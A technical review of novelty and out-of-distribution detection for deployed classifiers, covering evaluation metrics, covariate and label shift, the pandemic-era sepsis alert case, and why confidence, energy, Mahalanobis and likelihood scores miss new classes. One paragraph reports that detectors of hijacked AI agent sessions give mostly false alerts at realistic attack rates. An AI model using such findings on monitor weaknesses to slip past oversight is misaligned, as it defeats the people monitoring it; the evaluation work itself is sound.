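# Novelty and out-of-distribution detection for deployed classifiers: failures under distribution shift and possible guarantees

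## What does a novelty detector do, and what can change after deployment?

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those used to train a machine-learning model. Papers also call it out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and it overlaps much of outlier detection, anomaly detection and open-set recognition. The model is usually a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each new input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers cannot answer "none of these". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), calls this the closed-set assumption, under which a model trained on pictures of cats and dogs works as though no other class existed. Given a picture of a fox, it will answer "cat" or "dog", sometimes with great confidence, unless a novelty detector flags the picture first.

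Detecting new kinds of input would be hard even if the familiar ones, such as cats and dogs, stayed the same. In practice the familiar inputs change too, often at the same time and for the same reasons that new ones appear, and a detector can easily flag a changed familiar input as new.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) mentions a model that recognises certain skin lesions and then, in the clinic, receives a picture of a different skin condition. Suppose the classifier learned from photographs of moles and melanomas. Any photograph of a mole or a melanoma is a familiar input, and a photograph of a fungal rash is a novel one. The photographs from before deployment are the old data, and those that arrive afterwards are the deployment data.

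### Scores, thresholds and flags

The detector gives each input x a score s(x), higher meaning more novel, and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold t. Almost all detectors share this form and differ in where the score comes from; a common choice is the classifier's own lack of confidence. (Some papers run the score in the opposite direction, so that low values mean novel.)

A flag is useful only if it leads to a response. In the clinic, a dermatologist would examine the photograph and ignore the classifier's answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists human intervention, a safe fallback mode and an update of the model or its data as possible responses. The right one depends on why the input looked unusual. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026)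 points out that it may be best to discard a corrupted image, while another shift is a reason to adapt the model, and that a single score does not distinguish the two cases.

### How papers measure a detector

A detector can raise false alarms on familiar inputs and miss novel ones. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs it flags, and the detection rate, or power, is the share of novel inputs it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so engineers often fix a permitted false alarm rate, α, choose the threshold that meets it on old data, and accept whatever detection rate results.

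To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, most papers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a random novel input scores above a random familiar one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(s_novel > s_familiar) + ½ Pr(s_novel = s_familiar)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold used in practice. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a well-known detector, on a classifier of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with pictures of house numbers as the novel inputs. The AUROC was 0.90, but at the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, the detector missed 51% of the house numbers.

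FPR@95 describes one point on the curve, the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) define it this way. Other papers, including the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), instead report the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of *novel* inputs. The definitions differ because the meaning of "false positive" depends on which class is positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers disagree about this and that some don't specify it.

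The difference can be large. In an artificial example, 90% of novel inputs score above every familiar input, and the other 10% have the same score distribution as familiar inputs. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts 95% of the overlapping novel inputs, so FPR@95 is 9.5%. Under the other convention, the threshold must flag 95% of novel inputs, including half of the overlapping ones. It therefore also flags half of all familiar inputs, and FPR@95 is 50%. The AUROC is 0.95 under both conventions, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

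The last common measure is the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are right, recall is another name for the detection rate, and the AUPRC averages precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. It too depends on which class is positive. Unlike the AUROC, it also depends on the share of novel inputs in the test set. Random flagging scores about 0.5 when half the inputs are novel and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is, so AUPRC figures from test sets with different shares of novel inputs are not comparable.

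### The kinds of change

Write P_S for the distribution of the old data and P_T for that of the deployment data. If a fraction π of deployment inputs is novel, then

P_T = (1−π) P_T0 + π P_T1

where P_T0 is the distribution of the familiar inputs after deployment and P_T1 that of the novel ones. Wald and Saria (2023), in *Birds of an Odd Feather*, and Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, both work with this mixture, though they write α for the novel share. The simplest theory assumes that P_T0 equals P_S, so that the arrival of novel inputs is the only change.

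A *semantic shift* occurs when a class absent from training appears, as when the skin clinic receives its first rash photographs. This makes π greater than zero. The other shifts are changes in P_T0. *Covariate shift* changes the distribution of inputs but leaves the correct label for each input the same. For example, if the clinic changes its lighting, a mole looks different in photographs but should still be labelled a mole. *Label shift* changes how common each class is but not how the members of each class look. This happens if the clinic starts to take referrals of suspicious cases, so that melanomas become more common while melanomas and moles each look as they did before.

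Chaudhari and colleagues use *background shift* as a broad term for changes in the familiar inputs, including label shift, covariate shift and mixtures of the two, provided the shifted inputs stay within the range of the old data. Suppose a tenth of the old photographs came from patients' phones and a third of the new ones do. This change stays within the range because the old data already included phone photographs. If none of the old photographs came from a phone, the change goes outside the range, and the old data alone give no direct evidence that a phone picture of a mole is familiar.

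*Subject Information Extraction for Novelty Detection with Domain Shifts* (2025) gives a simple example of this harder case. The digit 0 is familiar from training, but at test time it appears on a green background that never occurred there. Standard methods often label such inputs as novel. (The paper uses "background shift" to mean a change in the literal image background, which is a different use of the phrase.) Whether that label is wrong depends on the task. Cai and colleagues note that a known class from a new source counts as familiar for a system that looks for new classes, but as novel for one that checks where its data came from. Here novelty means a new class, so flagging the 0 is a false alarm.

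Terminology varies between papers. Hodge and colleagues, for example, classify label shift as a type of semantic shift and illustrate it with the arrival of a new class.

### The sepsis tool in Michigan

Both parts of the mixture changed at once in American hospitals in spring 2020. The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial tool that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. According to Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, it scores the risk over the next six hours from 0 to 100, and the University of Michigan's hospital raised an alert at 6. The hospital switched the model off in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter co-written by the chair of the hospital committee responsible,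 attributes the spurious alerts to changes in the patient population during the pandemic, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

Wald and Saria interpret the episode as a mixture of a novel group, COVID-19 patients (P_T1), and familiar patients (P_T0). The familiar patients had also changed, because only people with urgent needs came to hospital early in the pandemic, and planned surgery returned later. The hospital could not simply exclude the new group, because diagnoses were not available when patients arrived.

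*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled operations account for some of that increase, because they removed patients who were less likely to set off the tool. But even if all 953 alerts had remained while the wards emptied, the share would have reached only 14%. The rest must come from sicker patients with familiar conditions, from COVID-19 patients, or from both, and the counts do not show which.

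The case is limited as evidence because Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. The tool was also weak for reasons besides the pandemic. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an external test in which it had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. It was also a risk classifier without a novelty detector. A useful detector would have had to flag the COVID-19 patients while accepting the other patients, who were sicker than usual as a group.

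### When novel inputs are few

Suppose that 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are novel. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 95 of the 100 novel inputs. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Of its 590 flags, 16% are right. In general, with detection rate D and false alarm rate F,

precision = πD / (πD + (1−π)F)

If a shift in the familiar inputs doubles the false alarm rate to 10%, there are 990 false flags and only about 9% of all flags are right. The detection rate has not moved. The effect of the novel share is larger still:

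| Novel share π | Flags that are right, F = 5% | Flags that are right, F = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 68% | 51% |
| 1% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1% |

All rows assume a 95% detection rate. On a balanced test set, the doubling looks like a small loss. But when 1% of inputs are novel, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half the flags to be right.

An ordinary shift, such as a change in the mix of familiar inputs, can double the false alarm rate. Suppose the skin clinic's detector flags 3% of familiar photographs from the clinic's camera and 23% of those from phones. If phones supply 10% of the photographs, the overall false alarm rate is 5%. If they supply 35%, the rate is 10%, even though every photograph is still of a familiar kind and the detector treats each one as before.

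The same arithmetic applies to real detectors. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that read the records of AI agents and look for sessions an attacker has taken over. One had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. Changing only the mix of harmless sessions moved its precision between 0.039 and 0.117. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied the share. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) studied detectors of AI-generated images and found that a combination of several detectors had a false alarm rate 9.4 times higher than a single detector's. If 1% of images were synthetic, only 13% of the combination's flags would be correct,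 against 57% of the single detector's.

"Rare" here means that π is small, which makes novel inputs harder to find. A separate question is whether the kinds of input that were rare in the old data stay rare among the familiar inputs after deployment. Wald and Saria assume they do and build a guarantee on that.

### What the detector's designer can see

In the example above, doubling the false alarm rate raised the number of flags from 590 to 1,085. There would also be 1,085 flags if the familiar inputs had not shifted and 6.5% of all inputs were novel, but 57% of the flags would then be correct, compared with 9% when the false alarm rate doubled. The number of flags therefore can't distinguish the two cases. What else could distinguish them depends on the available data, as do the guarantees that can be proved.

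Often the designer has *old data only* and must finalize the detector before deployment. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is among novel inputs than among familiar ones. Old data provide information only about the probability among familiar inputs. With them, the designer can make a guarantee about false alarms, provided that familiar inputs after deployment behave like the old ones. A guarantee about the detection rate also requires an assumption about what novel inputs look like.

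With *old data plus unlabelled deployment data*, the designer has a sample from P_T that includes the rashes, though nobody has labelled them. Research on this setting goes by several names, including open-set domain adaptation, novel category detection and learning from positive and unlabelled data. The sample lets the designer prove guarantees about detection as well as false alarms, but only under an assumption that ties P_T0 to P_S, for the reason the 1,085 flags illustrate. The sample also takes time to collect, and the first novel patients may pass through the clinic before it is large enough.

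Finally, the designer may have *some labelled novel examples*, such as a folder of rash photographs. The task then becomes ordinary classification, and the designer can measure the detection rate for rashes of that kind. But Valdenegro-Toro warns that detectors trained on known novelties tend to do well on those and fail on different ones, and recommends the approach only where the novel inputs are well known and expected.

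## Why do scores taken from a classifier miss new kinds of input?

A designer who has only old data must choose a novelty score without having seen a novel input, and usually takes the score from the classifier. Such a score can miss a new kind of input because the classifier learns only the features that separate its classes, and the new input may look ordinary on all of them.

### Three common scores

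A neural-network classifier first turns an input x into a list of numbers, its features h(x). From the features it computes one number per class, called a logit. If f_k is the logit of class k, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

*Maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the largest of these probabilities, the classifier's confidence in its answer. As a novelty score it becomes

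s_MSP(x) = 1 − max_k p_k

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the *energy* score, which also depends on how large the logits are:

s_energy(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j)

Suppose a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks gives a picture the logits 0, 6 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 403.4 and 2.7, which add up to 407.1. The probability of "cat" is 403.4 / 407.1 = 0.991, so the MSP score is 0.009. The energy is −log 407.1 = −6.01. A second picture has the logits −4, 2 and −3, each four lower than the first picture's. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probability of "cat" is still 0.991. But the energy rises to −2.01, so a threshold between the two energies would flag only the second picture.

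Liu and colleagues report a real pair of this kind from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier gave one of those photographs a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six novel datasets, using energy instead of confidence cut the average FPR@95 (here the share of novel inputs accepted) from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC, which measures the whole ranking rather than one threshold, rose only from 0.909 to 0.919.

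The third score uses the features directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_k of each class in the old data, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. The *Mahalanobis* score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that variation:

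s_Maha(x) = min_k (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)

If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, an input that differs from the nearest mean only by 2 in the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1. An input that differs only by 2 in the second feature scores 2²/0.25 = 16, because familiar inputs hardly vary in that feature.

Lee and colleagues preferred features because a classifier can be highly confident about an input that lies far from all its training data. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the novel inputs. At a false alarm rate of 5%, MSP detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Slightly adjusting each input's pixels and taking a weighted average of scores from several layers of the network raised the Mahalanobis score's detection rate to 96%.

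### What the scores measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that no such refinement can fix the approach, because these scores don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. MSP and energy measure how well one of the known labels fits, so they miss novel inputs that seem to fit a known label. The Mahalanobis score measures how unusual the features are, so it misses novel inputs with ordinary features.

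Their simplest test used a network trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified those with 95% accuracy. When they gave it images of dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training only required the network to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, which it could do without learning how cats differ from dogs. Confidence scores can't recover that difference, since the network computes its logits from the same features.

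Li and colleagues studied how much of the error comes from the features on larger problems, using four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and novel images, and tested it on held-out images. The oracle cannot be built from familiar images alone, but it estimates the best that any score based on those features could do. On the hardest novel set, ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, even the oracle made many errors. Li and colleagues call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible.

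That word is slightly too strong, because a linear oracle could miss a curved boundary. This may matter little in practice. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, compared linear and non-linear oracles and found that their AUROCs differed by only 0.023 on average. In three of its five tasks, the features limited detection, and no non-linear oracle exceeded an AUROC of 0.629.

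Even when the features contain the difference, a detector may fail to use it. Most feature directions are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty, and variation in them obscures the few that matter. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the most helpful directions, chosen with access to the novel images, and its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But in one network, the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting pictures of textures and of wild plants and animals. A designer would therefore have to know what kind of novelty to expect.

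Confidence scores also miss novel inputs because a network can be unsure how to label a familiar input and confident about a novel one. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and networks are unsure which to choose. When Li and colleagues compared these familiar photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the confidence scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks labelled novel pictures of striped textures as confidently as they labelled familiar photographs, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 models and three novel datasets, MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the averages for energy and two similar scores were also above 60%.

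One of their language results is harder to interpret. They took a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and treated SNLI, a set of sentence pairs written about image captions, as novel. FPR@95 was 95% or slightly more, about what random scores would give. But SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and a detector meant to find new classes should accept SNLI inputs.

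Mistakes in the benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, on a set of scanned documents. The test treated memos as a novel class, but the model's training data included memos. After Balachandran removed them, the same detector scored 0.911. The gap that Li and colleagues describe remained after this correction. In 19 clean settings, oracles trained with labels reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data closed the gap.

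### Proposed remedies

Since confidence and feature distance can fail on different inputs, some detectors combine them. Li and colleagues tested both the well-known hybrid ViM and a plain sum of the normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores. The sum helped some models detect textures but had no clear advantage on the other two datasets, and ViM did not consistently beat the single scores. A combination can't help when the features of familiar and novel inputs coincide, as they did for cats and dogs.

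*Outlier exposure* changes the training instead. The designer collects a set of outliers, meaning inputs that belong to none of the classes, and trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly over all classes when it sees one:

loss = (usual loss on familiar inputs) + λ · (loss on outliers, with equal probabilities as the target)

The constant λ sets how much weight the outliers get. Training with outliers works very well on standard benchmarks. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, outlier exposure reduced average FPR@95 to 8.5%, and a variant that trains the energy score directly reduced it to 3.3%, compared with 33% for the energy score without such training.

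Outlier exposure can make a classifier less accurate when familiar inputs change. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with and without it. Exposure improved detection on most novel datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look little like the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10 points on familiar classes under covariate shift, such as blurred or noisy images and photographs from other collections. A classifier trained to give low confidence to everything outside its old data also gives lower confidence to a mole photographed with a new camera.

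A more direct remedy is to add an "other" class to the classifier and train it with examples of that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as "other", but did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups or skyscrapers. Valdenegro-Toro warned of the same weakness in detectors trained on known novelties.

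*Bayesian methods* and *ensembles* try to separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous image from uncertainty caused by having too little training data to determine which model is right. The second kind, called epistemic uncertainty, shows up as disagreement among plausible models, and in principle that disagreement grows away from the training data. Li and colleagues object that it also shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data on cats and dogs, all plausible models would agree, but the classifier could still be shown an airplane. They tested this with a Bayesian final layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary model, though it ended up no worse. The experiment shows that the advantage of these methods can disappear as familiar data accumulate.

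### Likelihood does not settle the matter

A generative model learns how probable each input is among the old data, instead of how to divide the inputs into classes. The designer could then flag improbable inputs as novel. This can fail badly on raw images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.091 for the approximate likelihood of a diffusion model, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data. This means the model gave the house number a higher likelihood than the familiar photograph in about 91% of comparisons.

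Better modelling would not fully solve this. By Bayes' rule,

P(novel | x) = π · p(x | novel) / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of x in the deployment data as a whole. Ranking inputs by p(x | novel) / p(x) gives the same order as the ideal score, the likelihood ratio p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar). A generative model of the old data supplies only the denominator.

Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. The likelihood ratio of novel to familiar is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best detector flags large values and has an AUROC of 0.921. A detector that uses the exact density of familiar inputs flags values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is 0.855. It treats 2 and −2 alike because they are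 equally probable among familiar inputs, but 2 is about seven times as probable among novel inputs as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 1/400 as probable.

A badly wrong model would do better here. If the designer centres the familiar distribution far to the left of 0, the improbable inputs are those with large x, and the AUROC returns to 0.921. Li and colleagues found something similar with real features. They fitted the statistical model behind the Mahalanobis score to ImageNet features, then replaced its covariance matrix step by step with a trivial one. The fit to familiar data got worse at each step, while detection of ImageNet-OOD improved.

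Density also depends on how the input is described. Suppose a dataset contains squares, with all side lengths between 0 and 3 equally likely. A square of side 0.5 and one of side 2 have the same density over side length, but the smaller one has four times the density of the larger over area. The likelihood ratio is the same either way, because switching from side length to area multiplies both of its densities at any given square by the same factor.

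*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that density ranks inputs optimally if novel inputs are spread uniformly. The ratio p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar) is then a constant divided by p(x | familiar). But whether inputs are uniform depends on how they are described. For example, squares with uniformly distributed side lengths do not have uniformly distributed areas. The result is therefore useful only if we can find a description in which novel inputs are roughly uniform.

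Järve and colleagues suggest that a network's features are a better basis for likelihood than pixels. They fitted a diffusion model to the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier and used its likelihood to detect images from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 other classes, with an AUROC of 0.869. With the two datasets swapped, the AUROC was 0.731. They consider this competitive with leading detectors. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, likewise found that likelihood performs on a par with the best methods when computed in the feature space of pretrained networks. Both results support likelihood as one good score among several, but a density over features still can't detect a difference that the features don't capture.

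### Larger models and the choice of detector

Better features improve detection, as we would expect if the features are the bottleneck. Barkley and colleagues took networks that others had trained on very large datasets and, without changing them, compared a Mahalanobis score that uses no class labels with ReSCOPED, a more elaborate score based on a small diffusion model. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score for three sizes of DINOv3, an image model. SSB-hard and NINCO are two difficult sets of novel classes, tested against 200 familiar ImageNet classes. The last column gives the gap between the two detectors' averages on these sets.

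| DINOv3 size | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO | Gap between detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 | 0.093 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 | 0.037 |
| Large | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 | 0.005 |

The choice between these two detectors hardly matters with the largest model. Language models gave less consistent results. On one set of user requests, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.791 with BERT, a model from 2018, to 0.903 with the largest of three Qwen3 models. On a set of film reviews, it was 0.965 with BERT and lower with all three Qwen3 models.

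Li and colleagues also found that scale helps only slowly. The largest image model they tested, a version of DINOv2, still had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical detector fell well short of the oracle. At the usual threshold, the model accepted 45% to 56% of the novel images, depending on the confidence score, while a standard ResNet-50 accepted 77% to 82%.

They also point out that pretraining complicates such comparisons. ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and models pretrained on that collection did much better at detection with almost no change in accuracy. Their pretraining data had already included the classes that the benchmark treats as novel. This is a real advantage for a deployed detector, since a skin clinic would benefit from a network pretrained on images of rashes. But the benchmark then overstates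 how well the detector would handle kinds of input that are also missing from the pretraining data.

The clinic's task is harder than these benchmarks suggest, because all its training images are of one type. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that a classifier trained on a single domain discards the features that identify the domain. If every training image shows skin, recognising skin doesn't help to choose a label, so the classifier may fail to flag a chest X-ray. Using a general pretrained network largely fixes this, but it doesn't solve the problem of new classes within the domain. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), which covers eight single-domain datasets, a Mahalanobis score on such a network had an FPR@95 of 1% for images from outside the domain and 81% for new classes within it. The paper describes detecting these new classes as "largely unsolved", and the clinic faces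 the same problem with new kinds of rash.

How well a classifier's scores reveal novel inputs depends on how it was trained as well as on its size. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained differently, testing 21 detectors on each with eight datasets of novel inputs. Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76%, the level reached by the original training method, then declined slightly as newer methods raised accuracy further (a rank correlation of −0.08). A better classifier therefore doesn't always bring better detection, contrary to common belief. Some newer methods train on blends of two images, which narrows the range of the largest logits, so the values for familiar and novel inputs overlap more.

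No detector was best for all 56 models. The match between detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the detector or the training method did alone. Several leading detectors, including ReAct and SCALE, did best or nearly best on models trained with the original method, the kind their developers had probably tuned them on.

Krumpl and colleagues also found that not every score confuses novelty with uncertainty about the label. MSP separated novel inputs from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 0.677. GRAM, which uses statistics of the features at several layers, scored 0.897 in both cases. Confidence scores are therefore much more prone than GRAM to mistaking a hard familiar input for a new one.

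Designers would benefit from knowing in advance which detector suits a given network. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested 22 scores and found a pattern in which ones did best. In convolutional networks, an older type of image model, energy and the largest logit did best when novel classes resembled familiar ones, and scores based on the geometry of the features did better as the resemblance weakened. In vision transformers, a newer type, the best scores mostly measured how badly a few main feature directions reconstruct the input.

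They then tried to predict a shortlist of detectors from the geometry of the familiar features alone, such as how tightly each class clusters. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional network and applied it to another. Compared with always using the best single detector, the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55–80%. That figure assumes the designer then picks the best of the roughly eight detectors on the list, which would require novel examples. But the predicted shortlist did only about as well as a random one of the same size on 47 ImageNet models and on vision transformers.

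## What happens to a detector when familiar inputs change?

When the familiar inputs change, a detector's threshold may stop giving the intended false alarm rate, and its score may stop ranking novel inputs above familiar ones. Moving the threshold can correct the false alarm rate but not the ranking.

Oza, Nguyen and Patel (2020), in *Multiple Class Novelty Detection Under Data Distribution Shift*, warned that a detector may mistake a known class for a new one when the deployment data differ from the original data, and noted that researchers often ignored this. They improved existing detectors by training the network to produce similar features for both. Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, described the same problem in detectors trained only on "normal" examples, which mistake shifted normal examples for anomalies.

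### Threshold failure and ranking failure

Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and those of novel inputs follow N(3,1). The designer sets the threshold at 1.645, which 5% of familiar inputs exceed. For two normal distributions with variance 1,

AUROC = Φ((mean of novel scores − mean of familiar scores) / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that an N(0,1) variable falls below z. Here the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.98. The table shows what happens if the familiar scores rise by 1, and if both groups' scores do. The last column gives the detection rate after the designer has moved the threshold to bring the false alarm rate back to 5%.

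| | False alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC | Detection rate with a corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 5% | 91% | 0.98 | 91% |
| Familiar scores rise by 1 | 26% | 91% | 0.92 | 64% |
| Both groups rise by 1 | 26% | 99% | 0.98 | 91% |

When both groups rise together, only the threshold has failed. Raising it by 1 restores the original performance. A paper that reports only the AUROC would show no harm at all, although false alarms have increased fivefold. (A real drift can be milder: in one measured case, a fixed threshold came to give 1.94 times the intended false alarm rate.)

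When only the familiar scores rise, the detector also ranks novel inputs above familiar ones less reliably. The designer must now choose between many more false alarms and many more misses, even though the AUROC falls only to a respectable-looking 0.92. If 1% of inputs are novel and the threshold stays at 1.645, the share of flagged inputs that are novel drops from 16% to 3%.

Correcting the threshold also requires knowing how far the scores of familiar inputs have moved. The skin clinic could measure this with a few hundred new photographs of confirmed moles, but not with unlabelled photographs, because it could not tell whether the moles' scores had shifted or more rashes had arrived.

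### Benchmarks that include shifted familiar inputs

Most benchmarks take their familiar test images from the same source as the training images, so they can't reveal either failure. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) proposed tests that add covariate-shifted images of the known classes and count them as familiar. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, illustrates the principle with a blurry dog, which a network should still recognise as a dog.

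In one test, Yang and colleagues use a classifier of handwritten digits. House numbers photographed in the street count as familiar because they show the same ten digits, while letters and pictures of clothes in the style of the training images count as novel. A detector that responds to style would get both groups wrong. The energy score failed to separate familiar from novel images at all. Another test uses a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source in Spain. X-rays from other hospitals count as familiar, and X-rays of bones count as novel.

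Their own detector, SEM, tries to subtract the effect of style. It estimates the density of an image's high-level features, which mix content with style, and the density of simple statistics from the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style. With higher values meaning more novel, the score is

s_SEM(x) = log p(style) − log p(features)

A familiar digit in an unusual style makes both densities low, so the two effects roughly cancel. The cancellation is exact only if style and content vary independently. They would not be independent in a clinic that photographs suspicious moles with a special camera.

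The problem persists in results from 2026. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) tested more than 20 detectors on full-spectrum versions of two ImageNet benchmarks. The table compares the average AUROC of five of them on the ordinary and full-spectrum versions. One is the energy score itself, and the other four edit the network's features or weights before computing it. RAS is the method the paper proposes.

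| Detector | 200 classes, ordinary | 200 classes, full-spectrum | 1,000 classes, ordinary | 1,000 classes, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| ReAct | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DICE | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| RAS | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| ASH-S | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

ASH-S had the best average of any detector on both full-spectrum versions, but even its AUROC fell by 0.24 on the smaller one. The drop on shifted images alone is larger, because the familiar images in a full-spectrum test also include ordinary ones. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for ordinary and shifted familiar images, so if the energy detector scores 0.88 on the ordinary images and 0.59 overall, it must score below 0.59 on the shifted ones.

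The hardest novel set, SSB-hard, contains classes that resemble the familiar ones. On the 200-class benchmark, 15 of the 23 detectors listed had an AUROC below 0.5 against it.

### How a shift spoils the ranking

A shift that moves all scores by the same amount preserves their ranking, but shifts often change the ranking. In *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) explain that this happens because a detector trained only on familiar examples cannot separate the shared properties that matter from those that don't. In one of their tests, familiar images are scans of healthy brains and novel ones show tumours. All the training scans include the skull, but the shifted scans do not. A detector that relies on the skull to identify familiar scans will label every shifted scan novel, with or without a tumour.

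Researchers compared ten existing detectors on 12 pairs of datasets with the same content but different styles, such as photographs of German streets paired with street scenes from a video game. The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 in the training style and from 0.58 to 0.64 in the other style. On brain scans, one detector fell from 0.986 to 0.437. GNL, which Cao and colleagues had designed to withstand such shifts, fell from 0.78 to 0.58 on average.

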